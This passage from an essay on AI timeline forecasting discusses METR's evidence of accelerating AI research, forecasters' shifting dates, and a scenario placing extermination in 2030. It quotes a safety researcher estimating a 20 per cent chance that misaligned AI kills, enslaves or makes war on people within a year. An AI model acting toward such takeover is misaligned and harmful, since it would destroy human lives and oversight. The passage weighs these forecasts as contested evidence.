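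Evidence like this warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR wasn't looking for this result, since its team hadn't expected much acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

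Several of the methods in the November update extend a recent trend, and the acceleration behind the new dates had lasted only about a year, whereas Jevons had ten years of coal returns. Mowshowitz accepts that progress is speeding up, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of an AI that can replace the researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also worries that some people are overreacting. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a group whose dates have moved four years later and then most of the way back in nineteen months can't know the date to within a year or two. It is too early to judge the scenario's central forecast or the extermination it places in 2030.

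In response to the November news, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also wrote that there was "maybe" a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, because people would be dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thinks the calm tone of such statements is so odd that it stops people from believing them. The tone has no bearing on whether Shlegeris is right. He gave a probability and a date, which Ehrlich's critics would have to accept as good practice. Anyone can check the forecast in November 2027, although a year without catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it.
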